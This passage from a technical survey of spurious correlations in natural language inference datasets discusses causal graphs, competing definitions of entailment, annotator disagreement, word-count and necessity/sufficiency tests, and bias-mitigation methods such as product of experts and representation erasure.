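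Veitch and colleagues chose the writer's graph for MultiNLI. They trained BERT with a penalty for violating one condition or the other, grouped the pairs by label and by the presence of negation, and measured accuracy in the worst group. As they had predicted, the within-label penalty improved worst-group accuracy considerably while lowering overall accuracy only slightly, and the other penalty did not improve it. When the penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer to every pair.

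This is weaker support for the writer's graph than it seems. The within-label penalty pushes a model to do equally well with and without negation inside each label, which raises accuracy in the worst group. The penalty would probably have done well on this measure whichever way the arrows pointed. The paper's adjective swaps in product reviews are more informative because they tested invariance directly. When the label caused the text, the penalty for overall dependence made the model *more* sensitive to the swaps, so using the condition from the wrong graph can do harm.

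Their diagram also does not quite fit SNLI or MultiNLI. It links the cue and the label through a common cause or through selection, but annotators had to write a hypothesis for each of the three labels for every premise, which leaves no obvious common cause. More likely, people negate because they were told to write something false, so the label causes the cue. The within-label condition still holds, because the label still accounts for the whole link between the cue and the unaffected text. But negation becomes harder to describe as a style that merely accompanies the label. Eisenstein suggests that when labels cause text, the question about invariance becomes whether changing the label would change the feature, as it presumably would for "not" in a crowdsourced corpus.

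The condition depends on how the cue and the label came to be associated, as well as on who supplied the label. Veitch and colleagues derive the within-label condition for the reader's graph too, if the association is purely spurious and comes from selection alone. A team that filters its pairs by label and wording could create such an association even when readers supply the labels.

### Four definitions and two boats

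An annotator in the reader's graph needs a definition of entailment to judge by. At least four have been influential, and they don't all lead to the same label for Bowman and colleagues' example, in which the premise is "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and the hypothesis is "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean".

Under strict logical entailment, the hypothesis must be true in every possible situation where the premise is true. Boats can sink in both oceans, so neither sentence implies or excludes the other, and the pair is neutral. World knowledge affects the label only where it is part of the words' meanings. The plausibility of the hypothesis doesn't matter unless the hypothesis is necessarily true or necessarily false. For example, every premise entails "Either a boat sank or no boat sank", so the hypothesis alone determines the label of some pairs.

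The Recognizing Textual Entailment challenges, a series of shared evaluations that began in 2005, used a looser definition by Ido Dagan and his collaborators, under which a premise entails a hypothesis if a typical reader of the premise would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. Someone who reads that a boat sank in the Pacific would not normally conclude that one sank in the Atlantic, so the pair is not an entailment on this reading. But boats have sunk in the Atlantic for centuries, so a reader who takes the hypothesis literally will think it almost certainly true. Whether that makes the pair an entailment depends on whether the premise must contribute to the inference. If it need not, the causal graph has a direct arrow from the hypothesis's plausibility to the label.

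Glickman, Dagan and Koppel removed this arrow by comparing two probabilities. On their definition, a text *t* entails a hypothesis *h* if learning *t* makes *h* more probable:

*P*(*h* | *t*) > *P*(*h*)

A hypothesis no longer benefits from being plausible, because the text has to raise its probability above the initial value. A hypothesis that was already certain can't be entailed by anything, which is the reverse of what logic implies. In the boats example, entailment depends on the probability model. If sinkings in the two oceans are independent, the premise doesn't change the hypothesis's probability, so entailment fails. If a war or a bad storm season makes both more likely, the premise raises the probability slightly and entailment holds.

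Taken literally, the inequality counts too many pairs as entailment. McCoy and colleagues count "The actor was paid by the judge" as not entailing "The actor paid the judge". But learning that the judge paid the actor makes it somewhat more likely that the actor also paid the judge, because it shows that the two had dealings. On this definition the shared words would be legitimate evidence, because they show that both sentences concern the same people. Also requiring the hypothesis to be highly probable given the premise would exclude this pair, but the label would then depend again on how plausible the hypothesis is on its own.

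Under SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same scene, the two boat sentences contradict each other. The instructions allow world knowledge to influence the label, but plausibility should matter only when it amounts to certainty, because a hypothesis that merely might be true is neutral. The convention also lets wording affect the label by changing which event a reader has in mind. If the hypothesis said "Another boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean", few readers would still see a contradiction.

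| Definition | The two boats | World knowledge influences the label | Plausibility of the hypothesis influences the label | Wording influences the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict logic | Neutral | Only as part of word meaning | Only if logic alone makes it true or false | Through meaning |
| Typical reader's inference | Not entailed, on the usual reading | Yes | Yes, unless the text must contribute | Through meaning and what it suggests |
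| Raised probability | Depends on how sinkings are related | Yes, through the probabilities | Only as a baseline to beat | Through its effect on the probability |
| Same scene (SNLI) | Contradiction | Yes | Only if it amounts to certainty | Through meaning and the choice of event |

These differences in how the label is defined affect the verdict on a cue, even when the texts and the edit are the same. If the hypothesis is changed to "No boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean", the pair stays neutral under strict logic, so the label is invariant to negation here. Under SNLI's convention, the label changes from contradiction to what most readers would call entailment, because the only sinking in the scene happened in the Pacific.

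The same-scene convention is easiest to apply when both sentences are taken to describe one photograph. Bowman and colleagues note that with the caption "A dog is lying in the grass", a worker could safely assume that the dog was the most prominent thing in the picture, and probably the only dog. In another of their examples, "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" only if "the city" means New York. Readers of MultiNLI have no picture to help them settle such questions.

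### How much knowledge of the world to allow

Computational linguists argued in 2005 and 2006 about how narrowly to define the task. Some wanted to separate inferences by source. Because of what "forgot to" means, "She forgot to lock the door" implies that she didn't lock it. Other inferences rely on assumptions about cooperative speakers or on facts about the world. If a test keeps these apart, its designers know which arrow in the causal graph accounts for each label.

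Manning (2006), in *Robust Textual Inference*, described a much more open task, in which a system should draw conclusions from any text "as a human would", using whatever common sense is necessary. He was interested in the practical problem of matching texts by meaning more accurately than a keyword search can. A system that did not use ordinary facts would be little help with that problem.

The counterfactual criterion is easier to apply to the narrower task because, with no arrow from world knowledge to the label, a researcher has fewer things to hold fixed and can predict more confidently how an edit will affect the label. But world knowledge is hard to separate from knowledge of meaning. A reader has to know that the Pacific and the Atlantic are different oceans to see any conflict between the two boats, and it isn't obvious whether this is geography or part of knowing what the names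 mean. Excluding common sense would also exclude much of what people infer when they read.

In practice, the open version largely prevailed. Manning helped create SNLI, whose pairs, by the team's account, draw "fairly extensively on commonsense knowledge". The drawback is that two annotators who know different things, or who disagree about what is obvious, can both follow the instructions and choose different labels.

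### When readers disagree

All five labels matched in 58.3% of the SNLI pairs that Bowman and colleagues had checked. An individual label matched the official one 89% of the time. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral.

One published pair has the premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella". Three people chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. The person who chose entailment may have taken the smile as proof of happiness and accepted that the costume was a fairy costume, while the person who chose contradiction may have pictured a different costume. Either may also have clicked on the wrong answer.

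Carelessness and real disagreement have different consequences for the criterion. If the dissenting labels are careless mistakes, each pair has a correct label that a majority vote will usually recover. If they reflect stable differences in how people read, there is no single label for an edit to change or preserve. An edit could change the judgments of two readers in five, turning a unanimous vote into three against two, without changing the majority label in SNLI.

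The overall figures could result from evenly scattered slips or from a minority of readers who consistently set a stricter standard for "definitely". If slips were independent and each of the five labels had an 89% chance of matching the official one, all five would match in about 56% of pairs, which is close to the observed 58.3%. To decide between the two explanations, a researcher would need to collect many more labels for each pair or ask the same people again later.

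The lower agreement on neutral hints that some of the disagreement is substantive. Random clicking should affect all three labels about equally, but differences in where people draw the line between "might be true" and "definitely true" would mostly affect neutral, which borders on both of the other labels. Bowman and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the limitations of crowdsourcing and partly to uncertainty inherent in this kind of inference. Their checkers were about 30 selected, trusted workers with instructions much like the writers', so a wider range of readers might well have disagreed more.

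The reader's graph therefore needs an additional arrow from the annotator's standards to the label. In the counterfactual question, "all else held fixed" must then include the reader. Otherwise, if one person labels a pair before the edit and someone else labels it afterward, the label can change even when the edit had no effect.

### Calling a path illegitimate

Even a complete and correct causal graph would not be enough to identify the spurious cues. It would show that world knowledge and the writer's habits affect the label by different paths, but someone would still have to decide which of these paths a model may use.

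Researchers make this decision on several grounds. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) examined how 287 papers explain what is wrong with a spurious correlation. In statistics the term refers to an association that is not causal, but only 12 of the papers (4%) relied on a causal definition. Most used one or more of four other standards, which Bell and Wang call pragmatic frames. The last column of the table applies each frame to negation in NLI.

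| A model should use correlations that ... | Papers | Applied to "not" |
|---|---|---|
| generalize to unseen data | 126 (44%) | Suspect, if the link with contradiction is weaker outside crowdsourced text |
| are relevant to the task | 104 (36%) | Acceptable where the word changes the meaning |
| are not socially or ethically harmful | 80 (28%) | Depends on what the model is for |
| a human would use | 53 (18%) | Acceptable when read together with the premise, suspect as a guess without it |

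Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the word "not" and still disagree about whether it is a spurious cue. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what the developer or user intended. Their survey is evidence of how researchers justify their concerns, but widespread inconsistency doesn't prove that no better standard exists. They do find a gap in the most popular standard, which is that a cue should generalize. No correlation holds under every possible distribution of data, so this standard is incomplete until someone specifies which data the cue should generalize to.

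The causal standard doesn't always match what people want from a model. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night sky, which both depend on the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the sky, so the association between them is spurious in the statistical sense. Yet the association is stable, and brightness would predict the tide quite well.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, reach a similar view from a practical problem. They trained models to predict which texts people prefer, such as the jokes that get the most votes and the papers that conferences accept, and had to remove cues unrelated to quality. They call a feature spurious when it is associated with the label through a path other than the quality the researcher wants to measure. The full causal graph would show the paths, but calling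 one of them illegitimate is "an argument rather than a statistic".

Their procedure shows how much depends on the argument. Some of its tests scramble the words of a text, and others compare only texts that are alike in some suspected respect, such as their date. A language model then decides whether each feature concerns the quality of the work or only the way someone collected, selected or presented it, and a second model settles disagreements. In a trial of the procedure, the statistical tests alone flagged 6 of the 68 features that Spangher and colleagues had recorded as spurious, and the other 62 depended on the final judgement. This proportion does not show whether the judgements were right, because there is no independent standard to check them against.

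Some of the judgements are debatable. For example, Spangher and colleagues classify unidiomatic English and grammatical slips as spurious cues to whether an academic paper is accepted. A researcher worried about discrimination against foreign authors would accept this, but a reviewer who considers clear writing part of a good paper would object. Their procedure doesn't resolve such disputes, but it records the decision and the evidence cited for it, so critics know what to challenge.

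### What a stated definition settles

Whether a cue is spurious depends on how researchers define the task, and they are free to choose that definition. But once they state the task, they can't reach any verdict they like, because some arrows in the causal graph are then fixed and researchers can be wrong about them.

SNLI's instructions settle several questions about what entailment means. Bowman and colleagues withheld the photographs because they wanted the label to be recoverable from the text, so a photograph showing that the woman in the caption is asleep has no bearing on the correct label. World knowledge does have a bearing, since the instructions mention it, so nobody can fault a model merely for using the fact that dogs are animals. A critic who prefers strict logic may object to the task, but not to the model on those grounds.

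Other conclusions are the same under all four definitions. The meaning of "not" can affect the relation between two sentences, but the label of a particular pair does not depend on how many other contradictions in the corpus contain "not". That number depends on the workers and their instructions. A model that becomes more confident of a contradiction only because the number is high is relying on something that none of the definitions includes, even if this improves its score on the corpus.

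Definitions of entailment can also disagree without making the answer arbitrary. "The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail "The actor paid the judge" under strict logic, SNLI's convention, or a typical reader's judgment. Only the definition that just compares probabilities counts this as entailment. A researcher who wants to defend a model's use of the shared words has to adopt that definition openly and accept its other consequences, including that no premise entails a hypothesis that is already certain.

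The instructions given to SNLI's workers leave some arrows in the causal graph undetermined, because they don't specify how much a "definite" falsehood must depend on the caption. If a caption describes a man on a bench and the worker writes that he is two hundred years old, the sentence is surely false, almost regardless of the caption.

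## Other tests for a spurious cue: single-word correlation, necessity and sufficiency

Applying the counterfactual criterion takes a causal graph, and even instructions as detailed as SNLI's leave some of its arrows open. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a test that needs only word counts. They define a *competency problem* as a task in which no simple feature, taken alone, gives any information about the label. If the task has *K* labels, then for every feature *x*ᵢ, such as the presence of a word,

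*p*(*y* | *x*ᵢ) = 1/*K*

Under *single-feature independence*, each word in SNLI would have to occur equally often with all three labels. Any other pattern counts as spurious, whatever the word means, so "sleeping" and "not" both fail the test.

The single-word correlation test also counts "amazing" as a spurious cue in film reviews. Gardner and colleagues concede that most reviews containing the word are favourable, and that a program that only has to sort reviews should use it. They object to relying on it in tests of understanding, because the meaning of a text depends on how its words combine, and a competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. In their view, a model that gains from the word alone has learned how often people use it, which is a fact about people's habits rather than about how language works.

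This argument has a gap, because a single word can inform a competent reader even if she doesn't rely on it alone. She can take "amazing" as a sign of approval, then change her mind when she notices the sarcasm. Single-feature independence is more convincing as a rule for building tests, because if no word predicts the label by itself, a model can do well only by combining words.

### How a slight preference becomes a detectable artifact

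To explain why real datasets break the rule, Gardner and colleagues imagine a writer who draws examples from a perfectly balanced supply and throws some of them back. Suppose there are two labels, and she throws back a negative review containing "amazing" with probability *r*. Half of the "amazing" reviews she draws are positive, and she keeps them all. The other half are negative, and she keeps a fraction 1 − *r* of them. The share of positive reviews among those she keeps is

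½ / (½ + ½(1 − *r*)) = 1/(2 − *r*)

The share is 50% if *r* is zero, about 56% if *r* is 0.2, and 100% if she always discards the negative ones. Gardner and colleagues claim only that many known biases produce data that look as if someone had written them this way, not that anyone actually does.

With SNLI's three labels, the same reasoning gives the word a share of 1/(3 − 2*r*) under its favoured label if the writer rejects it with probability *r* under each of the other two. If she rejected it one time in nine, its share would rise from 33.3% to 36%.

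To detect such preferences, they compute a *z*-statistic for each word:

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

Here *p̂* is the observed share of a label among the word's occurrences, *p*₀ is the share expected without bias (1/3 for SNLI), and *n* is the number of occurrences. A word with a share of 36% has a *z* of about 5.7 if it occurs 10,000 times, but about 1.8 if it occurs 1,000 times. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words, so they used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level (here 0.01) by the number of tests. The resulting threshold for *z* is roughly 5. The test therefore flags the word with 10,000 occurrences but not the one with 1,000, although the writers' preference is equally strong in both cases.

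A flag therefore means that a word's preference for a label is almost certainly real, though it may be small. Collecting more data from the same writers flags more words, even if their preferences stay the same. A word that appears with one label 36% of the time is flagged after about 7,700 occurrences. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer flagged words in a random 24% of SNLI than in the whole dataset.

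In the full dataset they flagged many more words than earlier researchers had listed. "Nobody" was an extreme case, but the words with the highest *z* for neutral were "for" and "to", and the highest for entailment was "there". The word "to" is not itself a sign of neutrality in English, but the results for "for" and "to" make sense if workers often wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose, as Gururangan and colleagues had found.

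Such small preferences can still affect a model. Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI inputs in which one text was a single word and the other was empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* against the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for that label was higher with the high-*z* words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On a much smaller dataset, RTE, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. They acknowledge that a one-word input is nothing like a real pair. The experiment therefore measures the model's initial leaning, not how much of it remains in context.

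The *z*-test is also easy to misuse. *ToMATO* (2025), a benchmark about inferring people's mental states, applies it to the words in the answer options of four benchmarks and flags any word whose *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. About 5% of reasonably common words would pass that threshold by chance. The flagged share of the vocabulary ranges from 1.16% for ToMATO to 6.04% for ToMBench. Rare words seldom pass the threshold, so the differences between benchmarks may partly reflect their size and how often their words recur.

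Even with the stricter threshold, someone has to interpret the result. Gardner and colleagues also studied which word a prepositional phrase modifies. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the phrase modifies the verb, and in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", it modifies the noun. They tested whether the verb and preposition alone predict the answer. With "have" and "of", the phrase almost always modifies the noun, as in "have a cup of tea". They exempt this combination because English grammar nearly fixes the answer. That is reasonable, but it relies on knowledge of the task, which the word counts were supposed to make unnecessary.

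They also asked whether editing a dataset could remove its single-word correlations. They proved that, under strong independence assumptions, the practical way to do this is for edits involving each word to change the correct label half the time. Two sets of human edits fit this result. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, the edits changed the answer 43% of the time for the median word, and almost no word in the edited questions correlated significantly with the answer. In a set of film reviews, the editors reversed the label every time, and the edited reviews showed much the same correlations as the originals. Edits that never change the label would miss the one-half target by just as much, so they are also a poor way to remove the correlations.

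### Why stop at single words?

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, distinguish three senses of "spurious correlation". In the first, a cue correlates with a label for no good reason, as "cat" does with contradiction in SNLI. In the second, the correlation fails to generalize to new contexts. The third and broadest sense, from Gardner and colleagues, includes every correlation between a single word and a label. Schwartz and Stanovsky note that people can disagree about whether a correlation is spurious in the first sense. For example, some would consider "not" a genuine indicator of contradiction. Applying the second sense requires deciding how badly a cue must generalize to count as spurious.

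The broadest sense avoids those decisions, but Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that it has no natural stopping point. Gardner and colleagues suspect every word because context can change what it contributes. Context can do the same to a pair of words. Their example is a training set of four phrases:

| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
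| not bad | Positive |

Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set satisfies single-feature independence. But a model can still label every phrase correctly by memorizing word pairs. If it has learned that "very good" is positive, it will mislabel "not very good", and it will have to guess at "good" alone, which contains no pair.

Balancing pairs of words as well as single words can remove the signal a model is meant to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate this with the "exclusive or" function (XOR), which takes two binary inputs and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Neither input predicts the output alone, but the two together determine it. Balancing the pairs would require adding a second copy of each example with the opposite output. Each pair of inputs would then appear equally often with both outputs, so the inputs would no longer predict the output. More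 generally, if the longest text in a dataset has *n* words, balancing all combinations of up to *n* words removes the whole signal.

The four phrases have the same structure as XOR, since "not" reverses the sentiment of "good" or "bad". Balancing the labels for each word pair would mean labelling "very good" negative half the time, which would teach a model the wrong meaning of the phrase.

The XOR example undermines the claim that a correlation is spurious because context can override it. That reason applies equally to pairs of words and longer phrases, so anyone who stops at single words needs a different one, such as wanting a test that a word-counting program can't pass. The example doesn't refute Gardner and colleagues, though. XOR is a perfect competency problem, since all its information is in the combination of features, and they acknowledge that the choice of which features count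 as simple is somewhat arbitrary.

Evidence about word pairs in NLI is more limited. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Jaimes (2025) ranked adjacent word pairs by their association with contradiction, using a measure that gives less weight to very common pairs. Each of the top 15 had a probability above 85% of occurring with that label. But a pair such as "nobody is" should predict contradiction anyway, because "nobody" already does. Showing that single-word tests miss something would require pairs that predict the label even though their separate words do not.

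Schwartz and Stanovsky also cite benchmarks whose creators filtered out examples that existing models easily got right. Larger models soon solved these benchmarks anyway. On HellaSWAG, a test of choosing plausible continuations, accuracy rose from 47% to 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky take this as a sign that bigger models use subtler correlations, but accuracy would also rise if bigger models were better at the task.

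They conclude that complete balance is undesirable as well as impractical, partly because it would remove the default assumptions people use when a text leaves something out. They would rather add examples of negation, sarcasm and metaphor, let models decline to answer, and replace large training sets with a few examples or none. They grant that balancing can reduce some harmful correlations, and they make an exception for social stereotypes, which they would want to remove.

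### Necessity and sufficiency

Counting words cannot distinguish a cue that affects the correct label from one that merely accompanies it. Joshi and colleagues separate the two with a pair of counterfactual probabilities. The *probability of necessity* (PN) of a feature *x*ᵢ for a label *y* is

PN = *p*(*Y*(*X*ᵢ ≠ *x*ᵢ) ≠ *y* | *X*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ, *X*₋ᵢ = *x*₋ᵢ, *Y* = *y*)

*X*₋ᵢ is the rest of the text, and *Y*(*X*ᵢ ≠ *x*ᵢ) is the label the text would have if something else took the feature's place. In words, one starts with an example that has both the feature and the label, replaces the feature, and asks how likely the label is to change. The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) starts from an example that has neither:

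PS = *p*(*Y*(*X*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ) = *y* | *X*ᵢ ≠ *x*ᵢ, *X*₋ᵢ = *x*₋ᵢ, *Y* ≠ *y*)

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the cue would produce the label. PS and the probability of necessity both depend on the rest of the text, so Joshi and colleagues average them over many texts to describe a cue in general. They define a cue's *spuriousness* as 1 − PS.

| Kind of cue | PN | PS | Example | What a good model does with it |
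|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Low | Low | "Titanic" in a film review | Ignores it |
| Necessary but not sufficient | High | Low | "Not" in an NLI hypothesis | Combines it with the other words |
| Sufficient | Either | High | Adding "the movie is brilliant" to a neutral review | May rely on it in most contexts |

The distinction matters because irrelevant cues and necessary ones both count as spurious under this definition, though only the irrelevant ones satisfy label invariance.

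Taken strictly, the definition is as sweeping as Gardner and colleagues' requirement, since any cue with a PS below 1 counts as spurious. Joshi and colleagues admit that context can probably change the effect of any feature in language. In practice, they would accept a cue with a high PS, but they don't say how high is enough.

The answer for negation could depend on the cutoff. The invented premise "A man is playing a guitar" entails "A man is playing an instrument", and adding "not" to that hypothesis produces a contradiction. The same premise is neutral towards "A man is playing for his friends", and adding "not" leaves the pair neutral. If all entailed and neutral hypotheses behaved like these and were equally common, the PS of "not" for contradiction would be 0.5. That is well short of sufficient, but it isn't obviously "low". Joshi and colleagues classify negation by reasoning about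 examples and give no estimate of PS to compare it with.

One of their synthetic tasks shows how far a cue's necessity can diverge from its correlation with the label. The input is a sequence of ten numbers, and the label is 1 if either the first two numbers match or the number 2 appears somewhere in the sequence, but not both. In balanced data, the presence of a 2 is independent of the label, so the cue satisfies single-feature independence. Yet removing the 2 flips the label, so its PN is high. "Titanic" is the opposite case, since it correlates with the label in the data but has a PN of zero. Neither test can therefore replace the other. Eisenstein used a toy grammar to reach a similar conclusion about single-feature independence and counterfactual invariance.

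In the same task, adding a 2 to a sequence that has none always flips its label, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. By the definition of PS, the cue is therefore perfectly sufficient for both labels and has no spuriousness, though Joshi and colleagues introduce it as a spurious cue. This happens because PS is calculated only on texts that don't already have the label, so with two labels, any cue that always reverses the label has a PS of 1. In ordinary speech, a "sufficient" cue settles the label whatever else the text contains, and measuring that would require including texts that already have the label.

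### Estimates from 20 examples

Joshi and colleagues estimated the probability of necessity (PN) for three cues in NLI. They masked each cue, used the language model RoBERTa-large to fill the gap with something different, and labelled the results themselves. Their estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for lexical overlap and 0 for punctuation they had added artificially.

They describe these results, from a random sample of 20 examples, as preliminary. Even if each estimate uses 20 examples of its own, the 95% confidence intervals are 0.56 to 0.94 for negation, 0.46 to 0.88 for overlap, and 0 to 0.17 for punctuation. These intervals separate negation and overlap from punctuation but not from each other. Labels from people with no stake in the distinction would also have been better.

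PN would still depend on free replacement in a larger sample, because it averages over the words to which RoBERTa assigns high probability. With label-preserving edits, PN would be zero for every cue by construction. The value of 0.8 for negation is therefore specific to free replacement.

It isn't clear that the 0.7 estimate for overlap measures overlap. In Joshi and colleagues' pair about the doctor and the actor, replacing "doctor" with "guard" changes the label and replacing "The" with "An" does not, yet both edits lower the share of hypothesis words found in the premise from 100% to 80%. Whether the label changes depends on which word is replaced, so 0.7 is closer to the chance that a random substitution alters the meaning.

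### Balancing the cue or erasing it

Joshi and colleagues then tested whether necessary and irrelevant cues respond differently to standard remedies. Their irrelevant cue was "!!", which they added to the end of hypotheses in MultiNLI so that a quarter of the pairs had it and 90% of those were neutral. Their necessary cue was overlap.

One remedy is to balance the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the label. In one experiment, RoBERTa-large was trained on one balanced group of pairs and tested on another. Accuracy hardly varied between pairs with and without "!!". For overlap, the groups were pairs in which more than 80% or less than 20% of the hypothesis's words came from the premise. A model trained on the high-overlap group did poorly on the low-overlap group, especially on entailment, even though overlap did not predict the label in its training data.

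The researchers suggest that the two groups require different knowledge. With high overlap, a model might need to know that "the whole week" means "the entire week". With low overlap, it might need to infer that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place. This explanation is plausible, but such a difference limits what the experiment can show about necessity. The researchers attached "!!" to otherwise ordinary pairs, so the "!!" groups differed in little else. The overlap groups occurred naturally and probably differed in vocabulary and difficulty too. Isolating the role of PN would require a cue that is irrelevant to the label but as entangled with the rest of the text as overlap is.

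Another remedy is to erase the cue from the model's internal representation. Joshi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect the cue, deleted the direction it relied on, and repeated the process. After about 300 rounds, the classifier could no longer detect overlap well, and accuracy dropped sharply on high-overlap pairs that were not entailments, though average accuracy fell less. Removing "!!" made no significant difference. When they removed negation, accuracy held up for longer and then fell suddenly. The representation had only 1,024 dimensions, so hundreds of deletions probably removed other information too.

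Ravuru and Srivastava found a similar drop in accuracy with a more direct method of erasure. After they erased the directions for the overlap, negation and length cues that they had confirmed with their edits, BERT's accuracy fell by about 15 points on MultiNLI and from 80% to 63% on SNLI. RoBERTa lost only about two points on SNLI, though they had confirmed fewer cues for it and so had fewer directions to erase. The losses are consistent with the cues being necessary, but they could also come from erasing useful information that lay along the same directions.

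Joshi and colleagues also measured how easily a classifier could recover each cue from the model after training with different remedies. The table gives their compression scores, where a higher value means the cue is easier to recover.

| Training | Negation | Overlap | "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.6 | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Balanced by subsampling | 2.6 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 2.8 | 4.2 | 42.9 |
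| Debiased focal loss | 2.9 | 3.9 | 48.5 |
| Extra weight on the worst group | 2.8 | 4.7 | 14.7 |

None of the remedies made negation or overlap harder to recover, which makes sense if a model still has to represent "not" to understand "not good". Joshi and colleagues say that "!!" became harder to recover. This is clearly true of subsampling and of weighting the worst group, but the change with product of experts was small, and the score rose slightly with debiased focal loss. So whether a model discards an irrelevant cue seems to depend heavily on the remedy.

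Balancing can improve results on a necessary cue, such as negation, without making a model insensitive to it. This is partly because ordinary training data contain few entailments with negation. Balancing gives those examples more weight, so the model trains more on combining "not" with the rest of the sentence. Erasing the cue instead removes information the model needs.

### When bias mitigation works

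Training a model to ignore a cue may not lead the model to the right answer, even if everyone agrees that the cue is irrelevant. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, built six artificial tasks in which they knew all the shortcuts. Each task contained two irrelevant cues: a particular word or number that predicted the label, and a match between elements of the two texts. They gave the training method information about the first cue only.

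One method was product of experts, which combines the main model's predictions during training with those of a second model that uses only the known cue, so the main model gains most by learning what the cue doesn't explain. The table shows BERT's results on the three tasks written in English. A model that ignored a cue would follow it about 50% of the time.

| Task | Follows the targeted cue | Follows the other cue | Accuracy with neither cue |
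|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms and antonyms | 90% → 50% | 75% → 100% | 68% → 70% |
| "And" and "or" | 85% → 50% | 64% → 75% | 100% → 94% |
| Pronouns that need common sense | 92% → 48% | 73% → 100% | 50% → 51% |

The method succeeded in all three tasks when judged only on the targeted cue. In the pronoun task, however, BERT switched to the other cue and still performed at chance without either cue. Another method, which gives less weight to examples containing the known cue, had similar effects. Ravichander and colleagues write that mitigation consistently increases reliance on the hidden cue, but this reliance fell slightly in three of the six tasks with their third method, which trains a model to be less confident on biased examples.

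They then removed the second cue, so that BERT had no other shortcut. On a task of picking the larger of two numbers, product of experts raised accuracy from 87% to 95%. On the pronoun task, no method got above 53%. Their explanation is that mitigation can help a model that is able to learn the task but has found an easier route, but doesn't help a model that can't learn the task. The tasks are artificial and most of the results are for BERT, so they are better evidence that these outcomes can occur than of how often they do.

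This affects how to read reports of successful mitigation in NLI. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) compares product of experts with ordinary training on 150 SNLI pairs that contain both negation and lexical overlap. Accuracy was 82.7% with the method and 78.9% without it, a difference of about six pairs, which sampling error alone could easily explain. In the examples printed in the paper, every hypothesis with "not" or "nobody" is a contradiction and both models label it correctly, as would a model that treated every negation as a contradiction.

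Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, use necessity and sufficiency in training. Their method switches off one component of a model's final layer at a time and rewards components that are both necessary and sufficient for the right prediction. They assume from the start that negation is spurious in MultiNLI. Their quantities can't justify that assumption, because it concerns the correct label and the quantities only describe what a model's output depends on. The lower bound they print for the joint probability is also flawed, because it reaches its maximum for a component whose removal never changes a correct prediction, and such a component is unnecessary.

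### Necessity in recent models

PN for a task and PN for a model are easy to confuse because both involve changing a feature and observing the result. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) measures PN for a model. It compares the features that language models cite to explain their decisions with how necessary and sufficient those features are when someone changes them. When Claude Sonnet 5 recommended an adviser, the order in which it cited features had a correlation of 0.57 with their necessity but only 0.27 with their sufficiency. In a task about monitoring prompts, the correlations were 0.57 and 0.70. Even a fairly accurate explanation of which features were necessary for a model's decision may therefore be a poor guide to which would be sufficient. These correlations don't show whether the model *should* have used the features.

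For negation, we can compare the two kinds of necessity directly by choosing questions whose correct answer has to change. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions about facts, logic and images. For example, "Madrid" answers "What is the capital of Spain?" but not "What is not the capital of Spain?". The researchers counted how often a model changed its answer among the questions it had answered correctly before the edit.

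Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer in 60% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 48%. Across the eight models tested, the figure ranged from 29% to 63%. When models changed their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right type, such as another city. The six open models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident of it. The models rely too little on "not" here, whereas researchers became suspicious of the word in SNLI because models relied on it too much. Under an invariance test, repeating "Madrid" would count as a success.

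Yoon and colleagues also ran a newer version of the erasure experiment. They took questions where Gemma 3-12B had handled the negation correctly and subtracted the average difference that negation makes to the model's internal representation. This brought back the original, now incorrect, answer in up to 49% of cases.

People seldom ask what is not the capital of Spain, so some models may have treated the "not" as a mistake and answered the question without it. That might explain some of the repeated answers, but it wouldn't justify ignoring "not" when labelling hypotheses, where the word is common and the writer almost certainly meant it.

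## Lexical overlap as evidence for entailment

Deleting words from a sentence often produces one that follows from it, so overlap and entailment would be correlated to some extent even without the crowdworkers' habits. Whether a particular deletion preserves entailment depends on the rest of the sentence.

### When a shorter sentence follows from a longer one

Deleting "happy" from "Happy professors mentioned the lawyer" makes the description more general, since all happy professors are professors. Replacing "dog" with "animal" does the same. A position in a sentence is *upward monotone* if a more general term can always replace the one there without making a true sentence false, and *downward monotone* if a more specific term can. Some positions, such as the one after "exactly two", are neither. "Exactly two happy professors resigned" does not entail "Exactly two professors resigned", because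 a professor who isn't happy may have resigned too, and the reverse inference also fails.

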